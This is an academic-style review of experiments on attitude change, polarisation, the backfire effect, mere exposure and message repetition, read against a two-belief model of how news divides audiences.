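To test whether one attitude moves another, researchers must change the first without directly affecting the second. Coppock and Green used four newspaper opinion pieces that argued for libertarian positions on rail funding, a flat tax, health care for veterans and banking. All four criticised government waste or interference in markets. If the rail article persuaded a reader that government wastes money, that reader might also become more favourable to a flat tax.

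The experiment used two online samples and an elite sample of congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people in finance. The table gives effects in standard deviations.

| Sample | People | Average correlation between answers on different topics | Effect on the article's own topic | Effect on the other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, Mechanical Turk | 3,001 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.004 |
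| Online, Lucid | 2,524 | 0.00 | 0.25 | -0.02 |
| Elite | 2,181 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The articles changed readers' views on the topics they covered, and some of the change remained a month later. Spillover to other topics averaged 1.4% of the direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval from -8% to 6%. This is not very surprising in the online samples, because views on the four topics were barely correlated to begin with. The elite sample is a better test, but its spillover estimate is less precise, with a confidence interval from about -26% to 26% of the direct effect.

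Coppock and Green then tested more closely related topics. They asked 1,087 people whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For half of them, the question specified employers with deeply held religious convictions. That wording raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, but it did not make people more sympathetic to religious objections in questions about same-sex marriage and school prayer. A replication with almost 3,000 people had similar results. The test is weakened by the fact that the two groups answered different questions, since people can think a religious employer has a better case than other employers without changing any of their attitudes.

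A third experiment avoids that problem. Coppock and Green reanalysed and repeated a study by Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White, who had shown people graphs of income inequality in the United States. When the vertical axis covered a narrow range, the same rise looked much steeper. The share of people who believed that inequality had grown was 26 percentage points higher with the steep graph in the original study and 23 points higher in the replication. If linked attitudes move together, the steep graph should also have made the economic system seem less fair. Belief in the system's fairness fell by 0.18 standard deviations in the original and 0.07 in the replication, but neither result was statistically significant. The graph may have had a small effect on belief in fairness, but it would be far smaller than the effect on beliefs about inequality.

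Coppock and Green cite one exception, a field experiment by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which doorstep conversations about transgender rights also changed opinions on gay rights. People also became more consistent when Coppock and Green pointed out contradictions in their survey answers. Between a quarter and a third of participants gave inconsistent answers, such as wanting smaller government but more money for education. Coppock and Green told a random half of these people about the inconsistency, then asked about five other areas of spending. Among those who wanted smaller government, the reminder lowered average support for spending by about 0.16 on a scale from -1 to +1. It had no clear effect on those who wanted larger government, but there were few of them. Simon and Holyoak describe similar research from 1960, in which William McGuire found that merely asking people about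 their beliefs on an issue could expose inconsistencies and lead them to make those beliefs more consistent.

A report that a politician has attacked a vaccine mentions both, whereas the article about rail funding never mentioned a flat tax, so readers had to notice the connection themselves. The missing spillover is therefore a bigger problem for simulations in which a change spreads through a network of ten or twenty beliefs than for the two-belief model, in which a change in one attitude doesn't affect the other until the next report connects them. A direct test would repeatedly present the same two things as allies or opponents and measure both attitudes after each report.

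Researchers disagree about how much spillover to expect from a change in one attitude to others linked to it. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt, in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, used maps of people's attitudes to predict which ones would change and by how much, then ran two experiments with about 3,000 Americans each. They think such maps are useful, but Keskintürk (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, counts the same work among the evidence that spillover is weak. Keskintürk adds that researchers who look for spillover and fail to find it usually leave the results unpublished. If so, the published studies make it look more common than it is. One explanation Keskintürk considers promising is that people update the belief being addressed but find it too difficult to work out what follows for all their others.

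### Predicting who will change

People whose beliefs conflict may still be more ready to change them. In 2022, Jonas Dalege and Tamara van der Does published a study of nearly 1,000 people who were at least somewhat sceptical of genetically modified food or childhood vaccines. According to *New model for predicting belief change* (2022), a summary from the Santa Fe Institute, they modelled 20 connected beliefs, including moral beliefs and beliefs about what other people thought. They used the model to estimate each person's dissonance, then showed participants a message about the scientific consensus.

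People with a lot of dissonance were more likely to change their beliefs after the message than people with little, who hardly changed. But Van der Does reported that people already inclined against the food or the vaccines moved further against them, contrary to the message.

*Integrating social and cognitive aspects of belief dynamics* (Galesic, Olsson, Dalege, van der Does and colleagues, 2021) sets out a simple measure of dissonance that shows how this could happen. It compares a possible belief with the person's related beliefs and with what their friends seem to think. Suppose someone's related beliefs point 80% towards "vaccines are safe" and 20% towards "unsafe". For each option, the measure squares the gaps between those percentages and complete certainty (100% for that option and 0% for the other), then adds the squares. Believing "safe" gives 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and believing "unsafe"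 gives 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. If the person's friends lean just as strongly the other way, and friends and personal beliefs count equally, both options have a dissonance of 0.68. The person will be uncomfortable with either belief, and a small push could send them in either direction.

The study supports the idea that inner conflict makes beliefs easier to change. It shows less clearly that discomfort is the reason, because it estimated that conflict from how people's beliefs fitted together. People who answer carelessly, or who have never thought much about vaccines, would also seem inconsistent and might give different answers later. Sceptics become more extreme only if they move away from the scientific message, while those who accept it become more moderate.

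## Experiments with contrary and mixed evidence

Some of the sceptics Dalege and van der Does studied moved further from the scientific message they had read. Psychologists have looked for this reaction for decades and have often confused it with two milder ones. Suppose Ann supports the death penalty, Ben opposes it, and both read a study that finds the penalty deters murder.

- **Unfair rating:** Ann thinks the study is excellent and Ben thinks the same study is poor. This is biased assimilation.
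- **Unequal updating:** both become more favourable to the death penalty, but Ann's attitude changes more than Ben's.
- **Backfire:** Ben becomes more opposed to the death penalty than he was before.

Ben can rate the study unfairly and still move towards its conclusion. If Ann moves further towards it than he does, the gap between them widens even though both have moved in the same direction.

### Two studies of the death penalty

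The best-known experiment on mixed evidence is by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979). *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* by Guess and Coppock (2018), who later repeated the experiment, describes the procedure in its appendix. Lord and his colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford students and chose 48 with strong, consistent views on capital punishment, 24 in favour and 24 against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method supported which conclusion, so neither side always had the better method.

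The students first saw a card with one study's result and reported how much it had changed their views, on a scale from -8 to +8. They then read about the study's method and the criticisms of it, rated how convincing it was, explained their ratings in writing, and again reported how much their views had changed. They repeated these steps for the other study.

| Average answer (-8 to +8) | Supporters of capital punishment | Opponents |
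|---|---|---|
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | -2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding no deterrence | -1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change after the result card: deterrence | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Reported change after the result card: no deterrence | -0.7 | -0.9 |
| Reported change after full details: deterrence | +0.8 | -0.9 |
| Reported change after full details: no deterrence | +0.7 | -0.8 |

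Supporters and opponents of capital punishment were both more convinced by the study that agreed with them, which is clear evidence that they rated the studies unfairly. The changes they reported in their own views are more surprising. After seeing only the results, both groups said they had moved in the direction of each study. After reading the details, supporters said both studies had made them more favourable to capital punishment, and opponents said both had made them less so. Lord and his colleagues concluded that mixed evidence polarises people.

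### Reported change and measured change

That conclusion relies on the students' reports of how their attitudes had changed. To report a change accurately, people have to remember their earlier attitude and compare it with their present one, and the students in Holyoak and Simon's libel experiment misremembered their earlier attitudes. A student who has just written a paragraph criticising the opposing study might also answer a question about change by saying how strongly they feel now. Someone who would have chosen 6 out of 7 both before and after reading could therefore sincerely report becoming more favourable.

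Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the same attitude question before and after the evidence and calculating the change themselves. In *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) compared this method with self-reported change across four studies. On capital punishment, people's own reports suggested polarisation, especially among those who had started with extreme attitudes, but the before-and-after measurements showed none. On affirmative action, people did not even report polarisation. Contrary to Miller and colleagues' prediction, people who reported becoming more extreme did not write particularly strong essays afterwards.

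A few people may still polarise. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao (1996) distinguished people who moved from a moderate position to a more extreme one from those who moved from neutral to moderate. They considered only the first group truly polarised, and found that such polarisation did occur but was infrequent.

Guess and Coppock repeated the 1979 experiment with 118 people recruited online and found the same pattern of unfair ratings and self-reported polarisation. Supporters of capital punishment said they had moved 2.58 points further in favour of it, and opponents said they had moved 3.06 points further against it. The original result is therefore reliable, but it may reflect how people describe themselves rather than how their views changed.

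### Motivated scepticism

Measuring attitudes before and after an experiment can miss polarisation, because someone who gives the most extreme answer the first time cannot give a more extreme one later. This is a particular problem for researchers who study polarisation, since they often choose people with strong views. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) suspected that earlier researchers had missed polarisation for this reason, and also because the arguments they used were too dry to arouse strong feelings. Taber and Lodge therefore measured attitudes with six questions instead of one and took their arguments from real political organisations, including the National Rifle Association.

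Politics students took part in two experiments, 126 in the first and 136 in the second. In one task, they rated four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action. In another, they chose eight of 16 hidden arguments to read, knowing only which organisation each came from. Both tasks came with instructions to be even-handed.

Students with strong attitudes or a good knowledge of politics rated their own side's arguments as stronger. They also spent 25–50% longer on opposing arguments than on friendly ones. When Taber and Lodge asked students in the second experiment to list their thoughts, most of the comments on opposing arguments were criticisms. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, had also found that people spend longer examining arguments against their beliefs and judge them to be weaker. Taber and Lodge use the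 term "motivated scepticism" for this tendency to accept friendly arguments at face value but look for faults in opposing ones.

Unlike most earlier researchers, Taber and Lodge also found measured polarisation. Among the most knowledgeable third of students who rated arguments about affirmative action, differences in attitude grew by about 27%. Two students who began 0.5 apart on a scale from 0 to 1 would typically have ended about 0.63 apart. Random error in the first measurement does not explain this growth, because it would tend to make the figure too small. Attitudes polarised among students who had rated the arguments most unfairly, but not among those who had rated them most fairly.

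These results are the best laboratory evidence that balanced arguments can polarise people, but they are not conclusive. Each figure comes from a group of about 40 students, and several of the results on gun control were significant only at the lenient 10% level. In the task where students chose what to read, the most knowledgeable took 70–75% of their arguments from their own side, so they may simply have been persuaded by a one-sided selection. No comparison group answered the attitude questions twice without reading any arguments, so some students might have become more extreme just from thinking about the topic for an hour.

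Taber and Lodge attribute the effect to automatic feelings rather than dissonance. They argue that political topics trigger these feelings, which then steer people's reasoning. They class dissonance theory among theories of "cold" thinking, which is an odd description of a theory about discomfort. Still, their alternative explanation shows that unfair rating is not a distinctive sign of dissonance. People might also have sensible reasons to doubt a study that contradicts what they already know.

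### Randomly assigned information

The 1979 experiment had no comparison group either, since every student read both studies. Guess and Coppock fixed this by randomly assigning the information each person received.

Their first experiment used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans and took place in June 2016, about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. One group saw graphs from an invented study in which states with stricter gun laws had less gun violence, another saw graphs showing the opposite, and a third saw neither. In the second experiment, 1,170 people watched two videos about the minimum wage. Either both were in favour of raising it, both were against, one was for and one against, or both were about an uncontroversial aspect of the subject. In the third, 683 people read two reports modelled on those of Lord and his colleagues. Each report found that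 capital punishment reduced crime, that it increased crime, or that the evidence was inconclusive.

| Outcome | Information received | Effect on people initially against | Effect on people initially in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for stricter gun laws (percentage points) | Evidence for | +2 | +1 |
| | Evidence against | -3 | -7* |
| Preferred minimum wage (dollars an hour) | Two videos for | +0.60 | +1.40* |
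| | Two videos against | -0.70* | -1.70* |
| Belief that capital punishment reduces crime (1 to 7) | Each report for | +0.31* | +0.12 |
| | Each report against | -0.20* | -0.36* |
| Support for capital punishment (1 to 7) | Each report for | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| | Each report against | -0.04 | -0.33* |

Asterisks mark effects that are statistically significant at the 5% level. The comparison group received no information about gun control in that experiment, and mixed information in the experiments on the other two topics. Every effect in the table is in the direction of the information. Of Guess and Coppock's 24 such estimates, only one was in the opposite direction. Evidence against gun control raised supporters' scores on a broader index of gun policies by a tiny amount that was not statistically significant. In the second and third experiments, the effects were smaller but still present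 at least ten days later.

In seven of the eight rows, the information had a larger effect on people whose views it contradicted than on people whose views it supported, partly because the first group had more room to change. For example, 93% of gun-control supporters in the comparison group still supported stricter laws, so evidence for such laws could hardly increase the figure.

The third experiment also allows a direct test of whether mixed evidence polarises people, by comparing those who read one report on each side with those who read two inconclusive reports. Polarisation would have made supporters of capital punishment more favourable to it and opponents less so. Supporters who read mixed evidence were 0.19 points more favourable than those who read inconclusive reports, and opponents were 0.06 points more favourable, but neither difference was significant. The opponents who read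 mixed evidence were also more likely to believe that capital punishment reduces crime.

Opinions can still spread out without backfire. The standard deviation of the preferred minimum wage was $4.28 among people who watched one video for and one against raising it, both with older presenters, compared with $2.77 among those who watched the uncontroversial videos. Guess and Coppock point out that this could happen because the videos affected some people more than others, even if no video moved anyone away from the position it argued for. A wider spread also doesn't necessarily mean that opinions split into two camps.

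People can move toward the evidence on average even if a minority move away from it. Guess and Coppock looked for such a minority with a statistical model that estimated each person's response from characteristics such as party and strength of opinion. Some people's estimated responses were away from the evidence, but none of those estimates was clearly different from zero. Guess and Coppock also suggest that backfire may be more likely when opponents are insulting each other than when people are reading calm descriptions of research.

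### The rise and decline of the backfire effect

Much of the recent interest in backfire comes from Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler (2010), who showed people mock news articles containing a false or misleading political claim, with or without a correction. After reading that weapons of mass destruction had not been found in Iraq, conservatives became more convinced that they had. *Processing political misinformation* notes that this effect appeared in data from 2005 but not when Nyhan and Reifler tested a correction again in 2006. They suggested the war had become less important to conservatives in the meantime. The same paper reports two further experiments, neither of which found backfire.

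In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) looked for backfire on a much larger scale. In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they tested corrections on 52 issues, deliberately including the polarised issues most likely to cause backfire. They found no backfire, but they did find unequal updating. They told Poynter (2016) that people were especially happy to accept a correction that contradicted the other side.

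Wood and Porter studied factual beliefs, which can change without any change in attitude. A person can accept that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and still support the war. There is some evidence of backfire in people's intentions. Guess and Coppock cite a 2014 experiment in which correcting vaccine myths made people who were already wary of vaccines less willing to vaccinate, and a 2015 study that found the same effect.

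Some apparent backfire may come from poor measurement, because random error in people's answers can look like a change of belief. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* notes that researchers have linked reports of backfire to single-question measures, which are often unreliable. It used several questions and failed to replicate an earlier finding that correcting vaccine myths backfires. Its experiment was mainly about a different mechanism, in which correcting a myth can make it more believable by making it more familiar.

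In *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (2020), Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer described a debate about whether the effect exists at all. Nyhan himself argued in *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* (2021) that later research and media coverage had exaggerated how general it was, and that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

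Researchers still disagree about how well corrections work. Chan and Albarracín combined 75 studies of corrections to false beliefs about science and found an average effect of d = 0.11 (95% confidence interval -0.04 to 0.26), from which they concluded that the corrections were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, and Chan and Albarracín (2025) have published a reply. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, found that the strength of the evidence depends on the method of analysis. These results give little support to backfire, because even the disputed estimate is slightly positive and its confidence interval rules out all but a very small average backfire effect. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to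 work best*, reports another analysis of many studies, which found that fact-checking can modestly reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

An experiment with newspaper articles comes closer to ordinary news exposure. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* reports on 935 climate sceptics who read either one of 60 articles about climate change or an article on another subject. The climate articles made the sceptics' attitudes slightly more favourable to the message overall, by 0.072 standard deviations, and raised their belief in the urgency of climate change by 0.230. On average, the sceptics did not react against the climate articles, although each of them read only one.

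### Gamers who moved the wrong way

*When the Shot Backfires* (Seetahul and Greitemeyer, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence for backfire. Across two experiments, 1,576 participants read summaries of real research concluding either that violent video games increase aggression or that they have no effect on it. Seetahul and Greitemeyer suspected that other researchers had missed backfire because they chose topics that did not threaten their participants and asked about beliefs so directly that people could guess the expected answer.

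Seetahul and Greitemeyer therefore measured beliefs indirectly. Participants read about six imaginary players, each with a stated level of aggressiveness, who played games of varying violence for different lengths of time. They then estimated how aggressive each player would be afterwards. If a participant's estimates rose with the amount of violent play, the researchers inferred that the participant believed violent games cause aggression.

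In the first experiment, with 788 people, those who rarely played violent games shifted their views towards research that found the games harmful. The heaviest players moved away from it and ended up estimating that violent games make people less aggressive. In a statistical model, the estimated chance of moving away from the research was 22% for people who never played such games and 81% for those at the top of the scale. The second experiment showed the same general pattern.

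The size of this effect is uncertain because the measure is noisy, with a correlation of only 0.11 between participants' scores before and after reading. The estimates for the heaviest players also depend partly on straight-line models fitted to all participants, most of whom played far less. However, neither problem easily explains why heavy players responded so differently depending on which research they were assigned to read.

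Dissonance is one of four explanations that Seetahul and Greitemeyer discuss. The research could also have threatened the players' freedom to play, their view of themselves as decent people, or their identity as gamers. Seetahul and Greitemeyer favour an explanation in which people exaggerate how much they differ from a threatening claim. Before the experiment, heavy players held much the same beliefs about games and aggression as everyone else, so the research clashed more with something they did most days than with an unusual prior opinion. Most listeners in the vaccine example have no such personal stake.

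### What the dissonance mechanism predicts

Under Festinger's theory, Ben could relieve his discomfort by finding fault with the study, becoming a little less opposed to the death penalty, or defending his position more strongly, as Batson's Christian readers seemed to do. Almost any result is therefore compatible with the general theory.

Zafeiris's two-belief model is more specific. Suppose Ann is at +0.6 on the death penalty, Ben is at -0.6, and both are at +0.9 on preventing murder. The study presents the two as allies, so K = +1. Setting ρ at 0.1, so that one report has a modest effect, and assuming that both people update, Zafeiris's equation gives:

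Ann: 0.6 + 0.1 × (0.6 × 0.9) = 0.654

Ben: -(0.6 - 0.1 × (0.6 × 0.9)) = -0.546

Ann and Ben both become more favourable by the same amount, because their attitudes are equally strong. Ann becomes more extreme through reassurance, while Ben becomes more moderate through dissonance. The model has no term for the quality of the evidence, so it does not predict that people will rate evidence unfairly. It also does not predict backfire, apart from small random movements, so finding none after one message does not refute it. Frequent backfire would have counted against it.

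Guess and Coppock's results fit this prediction fairly well, but ordinary persuasion would explain them equally well. Unlike ordinary persuasion, the model also predicts that Ben will care slightly less about preventing murder. None of these experiments measured whether a second attitude changed in this way. The minimum-wage videos could have been used to test this, because one presenter was Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary. If viewers who liked Reich but opposed a higher minimum wage had come to like him less, that would have been better evidence for the mechanism than their change of view on wages.

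The model is also unlikely to produce polarisation from evidence about the death penalty, because nearly everyone wants to prevent murder. If Ben's attitude to preventing murder stayed fixed at +1, repeated studies finding deterrence would eventually make him a strong supporter of the death penalty, like Ann. The same news can divide people only if they can change their attitude to either of the two things it connects, as they can with the politician and the vaccine.

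## Experiments on repetition

Most of the experiments so far gave people a single message, or a few within an hour, so they can't show whether small changes in attitude add up when similar reports keep arriving, which is the fourth step of the claim. Research on repetition has mostly used simpler material than political news, such as photographs of strangers. Much of it involves no conflict between attitudes, so it helps show how much repetition can do without dissonance.

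### Seeing the same thing again

Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that repeatedly encountering a thing is enough to make people like it more. He begins with a news story about a student who attended a speech class at Oregon State University inside a big black bag. According to the teacher, the other students were hostile at first, then curious, and finally friendly. Zajonc also used word counts. He asked 100 students to choose the more favourable word in each of 154 pairs of opposites, and in 126 pairs the word most of them chose was also the more common one. That could mean that people talk more about things they like, so he also ran experiments with nonsense words and symbols.

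If repetition only increased liking, it would work against polarisation, because regular coverage would make everyone think a little better of the politician, including people who had started out hostile. Exposure alone could polarise people only if it also increased their dislike of things they already disliked. Brickman and colleagues (1972) reported such a result: people who had not cared for certain abstract paintings liked them even less after seeing them again. Brauer (1995), in research on group discussion, cites this among the evidence that repeated exposure can polarise attitudes without any new information.

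Zajonc, Markus and Wilson (1974), in *Exposure Effects and Associative Learning*, point out that the decline for disliked paintings was only marginally significant and smaller than the rise for liked ones. A similar experiment, which used photographs of the same man dressed as a priest or as a prisoner, found no significant decline for the prisoner.

In one experiment, 96 students saw photographs of Chinese men from a 1936 *Who's Who*. Each photograph appeared between 0 and 25 times, for two seconds each time. The experimenters told half the students beforehand that the men were distinguished scholars and scientists, and told the other half that they were criminals. For half of each group, a recorded voice also named the man's field or crime, such as chemistry or arson, every time his photograph appeared.

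Without the voice, students rated even the supposed criminals more highly the more often they saw them, though these ratings started lower than the scientists'. When the voice named a crime at every showing, students found the men less good and less honest the more often they appeared. Their liking for the men hardly changed, and they still came to find them more handsome.

News about the politician and the vaccine is closer to the version with the voice, because each report repeats the connection. The experiment suggests that repeating a connection can have a cumulative effect over as many as 25 showings. But everyone who heard about the crimes moved in the same direction, and none had an earlier opinion of these men that the crimes could contradict.

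Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, measured extremity as well as liking. They showed 100 Americans Chinese characters, Turkish words and pieces of an abstract painting, some three times and others nine times. Participants then rated these items, along with others they had not seen, on a scale from -3 to +3.

| Times shown | Average liking (-3 to +3) | Average distance from neutral (0 to 3) |
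|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.28 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.11 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 1.18 |

On the scale used in the models, nine showings raised extremity from 0.34 to 0.39. Only the increase between zero and three showings was statistically significant.

Mrkva and Van Boven think that repetition works largely by making a thing stand out. In another of their experiments, people's reactions depended on how often an item appeared relative to the other items, and the absolute number of showings had no significant effect. If news works this way, a politician who appears in a hundred reports a month would arouse no stronger feelings than one who appears in ten, provided each gets as much coverage as their rivals.

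Mere exposure is one of the better-established effects in psychology, but it does not always appear. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports on an experiment in which participants saw some faces more often than others but did not like those faces any better. Across 81 articles, liking typically rises with repeated exposure at first and eventually falls.

### Saying it again and thinking it over

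Someone who hears about the politician every week may also tell friends every week what they think of the politician. In *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) tested whether repeatedly expressing an attitude is enough to make it more extreme. They showed 61 students the names of issues such as gun control and nuclear power, and gave them nine seconds to say aloud how they felt about each one. Some issues came up once, some three times and some five times. The students then rated their support for each issue on a scale that went up to 14 points from neutral.

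The average distance was 8.0 points for issues the students had not spoken about, 7.8 after one statement, 8.2 after three and 9.1 after five. The increase from 8.0 to 9.1 corresponds to a rise from 0.57 to 0.65 on the models' scale. The students had learned nothing new and nobody had contradicted them. Their spoken answers also tended to become more extreme and to include fewer explanations and qualifications, though these trends fell just short of statistical significance.

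Unlike mere exposure, repeatedly expressing a view makes people more extreme in the direction they already lean. In a mixed population, it could therefore produce two camps. Reassurance has the same effect in Zafeiris's model, but these students became more extreme just by repeating their own views.

It is less clear that their attitudes really changed. In another experiment by Downing and colleagues, 150 students answered questions about similar issues on paper. Those who had repeatedly circled one of two words, such as "good" or "bad", later gave more extreme ratings, but those who had used a nine-point scale each time did not, perhaps because they remembered roughly which number they had chosen. (The difference between the two groups was only marginally significant.) People who get used to calling something "bad" may simply be more inclined to choose the end of the scale with that label.

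A third experiment supports this suspicion. Downing and colleagues showed 55 students Chinese characters in shades of purple between red and blue. The students described each colour as it appeared and later recalled the colours on a nine-point scale. They placed characters they had seen eight times closer to pure red or pure blue than characters they had seen three times, although they had no stake in the colours. Norris (2011), in *Real or Artifact?*, examined two explanations for this kind of result. Repetition may really make people's evaluations more extreme, or people who are unsure what a scale means may use it to express their confidence.

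The most direct test of the claim about news would be to measure two attitudes after every report. But answering the same questions ten times might make people's ratings more extreme even if the reports had no effect, so the test would need a comparison group that answered equally often without seeing the news.

People may not even have to speak for their feelings to become more extreme. In the 1970s Abraham Tesser and colleagues found that thinking about something can have this effect. In one experiment, participants either had time to think about a likeable or unlikeable partner or had to do something distracting. Those who had time to think liked the likeable partner more and the unlikeable one less than those who were distracted. In another experiment, the longer people thought, the more likely their attitudes were to become extreme.

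Tesser's explanation resembles part of the claim about news. He argued that when people think about something, they gradually bring what they know about it into line with their overall feeling. Someone who dislikes the politician might remember a generous act and decide it was done for show. This is a search for consistency, but it can start without a conflicting report. Downing and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that people who think about something are silently repeating their opinion of it.

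On either explanation, news could polarise an audience just by reminding people of the politician, so a report about the politician's holiday would polarise them as much as another attack on the vaccine. To show that the connection with the vaccine matters, an experiment would have to compare repeated attacks on the vaccine with equally frequent reports about the politician that don't mention it.

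### Hearing the same message again

More repetition does not always make a persuasive message more effective. John Cacioppo and Richard Petty (1979) played 193 students a well-argued case for increasing university funding. Each student heard it one, three or five times. Some learned that the plan would not affect their tuition fees, and others that fees would rise by $70 a quarter. According to a summary of the experiment, *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?*, students who heard the message three times were more favourable than those who heard it once, but this gain had disappeared after five hearings.

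The students also spent three minutes listing the thoughts they had while listening. Critical thoughts became less common with moderate repetition and then more common again with further repetition, while neutral thoughts kept increasing. Cacioppo and Petty concluded that hearing good arguments a few times helps people appreciate them, but that after that people become bored or feel that someone is trying to pressure them, and start to look for objections. The number of arguments students could remember was almost unrelated to how much they agreed.

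The two-belief model leaves out this kind of wear-out, in which a report loses its effect because people are tired of it. But real news might wear out more slowly than the recording did, since each report can tell a different story about the politician and the vaccine.

Psychologists disagree about what repetition does to people's thinking. Claypool contrasts Cacioppo and Petty's conclusion with experiments by Garcia-Marques and Mackie, who presented a message against government controls on acid rain up to five times and found that people process repeated messages less analytically. A listener in that state would be less likely to find a reason to reject a report about the politician, and might also fail to notice that the report clashed with anything.

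In *Two faces of message repetition*, So and Song had 845 people read messages about limiting climate change in a repeated-exposure experiment. They proposed that people's existing attitude to a message affects whether repetition makes it easier to take in or tiresome. If repetition makes the message easier for supporters to take in but tiresome for opponents, it could widen the gap between them without causing conflict among either group's beliefs.

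Repetition also makes statements seem truer. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino gave students lists of 60 plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Twenty appeared every time. On a scale from 1 to 7, students' average confidence in these rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while their confidence in statements they saw only once stayed about the same. Later experiments found the effect even for some false statements that people knew enough to reject.

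This makes the third step of the claim a little more plausible, because people who dismiss the first report of an attack on the vaccine may believe the fourth. But people can become surer that the politician opposes the vaccine without thinking worse of the politician or the vaccine. Repetition should also make people on both sides surer of this fact, so it brings them closer together on this point.

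There is some evidence that repetition makes persuasion last. In one experiment, people heard a message once or five times and reported their attitudes immediately and four weeks later. Their attitudes lasted better after five hearings, especially if the source was credible. The claim that repeated exposure to news polarises beliefs, however, requires attitudes to keep shifting with further reports as well as to last.

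### Bad news about a favourite candidate

*The Affective Tipping Point* (Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson, 2010) is closer to the vaccine example. It examines how much bad news it takes for people to start liking a politician less. In an earlier experiment, Redlawsk (2002) found that voters may become more supportive of a candidate they like after learning something bad about them.

The researchers recruited 207 people in eastern Iowa, 189 of whom provided usable data. Each took part in a simulated presidential primary between four fictional candidates from their own party. For 25 minutes, headlines appeared and disappeared on a screen, and participants clicked on the ones they wanted to read. They could learn the candidates' positions on 27 issues, who had endorsed them and what they were like as people. Participants rated every candidate from 0 to 100 after about 7, 13 and 20 minutes, and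 once more after voting.

After the first rating, the computer began showing participants bad news about their favourite candidate. A supporter of abortion rights, for example, might learn that the candidate opposed those rights. Redlawsk and colleagues randomly assigned participants to five groups with different probabilities of seeing such news. All the groups saw more items that clashed with their views than the lowest probabilities suggest, because few people agree with a candidate about everything.

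| Planned share of clashing items | Average share participants actually read | Favourite's rating by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | Slightly higher |
| 10% | 24% | Slightly higher |
| 20% | 34% | Little change |
| 40% | 39% | Lower |
| 80% | 75% | Lower |

Redlawsk and colleagues then fitted a curve to estimate how ratings depended on what people had read. On this curve, support grows as the share of bad news rises to about 13%, which they call the tipping point. Beyond that it declines, and from about 28% it is lower than with no bad news.

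The evidence for the decline is stronger than the evidence for the initial hardening. The two groups that saw the most bad news differed significantly from the other three, but those three did not differ significantly from one another. The estimated tipping point is also lower than the average share of bad news in every group, even the one meant to see none, so its position depends heavily on the type of curve the researchers chose.

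The hardening looks clearer when participants are grouped by the share of bad news they actually read. Those who averaged about 20% bad news grew steadily fonder of their favourite, while those above the middle of the range began to like theirs less immediately. But participants' opinions and choice of headlines partly determined how much bad news they read, so those who read little of it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

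Other measurements fit the idea that people first defend a favourite and later give up. Participants spent about 0.6 seconds longer on a clashing item than on a fitting one of the same length. Those who had seen a little bad news remembered the most good things about the candidate afterwards. Before and after the campaign, participants rated how strongly ten words, such as "upset", "nervous" and "guilty", described their feelings. These feelings did not change among people who had seen the least bad news, grew stronger among those who had seen more, and rose less among those who had seen the most. By then, most of that last group had found someone else to support, and fewer than 20% voted for their original favourite.

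Redlawsk and colleagues argue that growing anxiety eventually makes voters pay closer attention and revise their opinion. They acknowledge that they can't prove this, because participants reported their feelings only after voting, and the rise in anxiety might have come from making a difficult choice. The result still gives some support to the second step of the claim, though the clash in this experiment was between a candidate people liked and positions they held, not between their party and a newspaper.

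### When a favourite loses support

In the two-belief model, each clashing news item should lower support for a candidate, so even a small amount of clashing news can't raise it. If a voter feels equally strongly about every issue, a clashing item lowers support by about as much as a fitting item raises it. Support should then grow if fewer than half the items clash and shrink if more than half do. If Redlawsk and colleagues are right that a little clashing news hardens support, the model is wrong about the effect of small amounts.

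The model also does not easily explain the result for the group that read 39% clashing items. Most of what they read matched their preference, yet they came to like their favourite less. This would make sense if clashing items had more effect than matching ones, as in the simulations of Kovács and colleagues. Some of the fall may be a statistical artefact, because the researchers followed whichever candidate a participant had rated highest, and a rating that is highest partly by chance tends to be lower the next time. That would have affected all five groups, so it does not explain why the groups differed.

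On average, participants in every group still rated their favourite above 50, the midpoint of the scale, even those who read the most bad news. This fits the early part of the model's path, where dissonance makes people more moderate, but 25 minutes was too short to show whether they would later come to dislike their favourite.

The experiment could not test the other half of the mechanism, because the researchers did not measure participants' views on the issues again. They would have missed it if, for example, a supporter of abortion rights had become less committed after learning that their favourite candidate opposed those rights. Participants could also switch to one of three other candidates and keep all their opinions, whereas the listener in the vaccine example may have nobody else to turn to.

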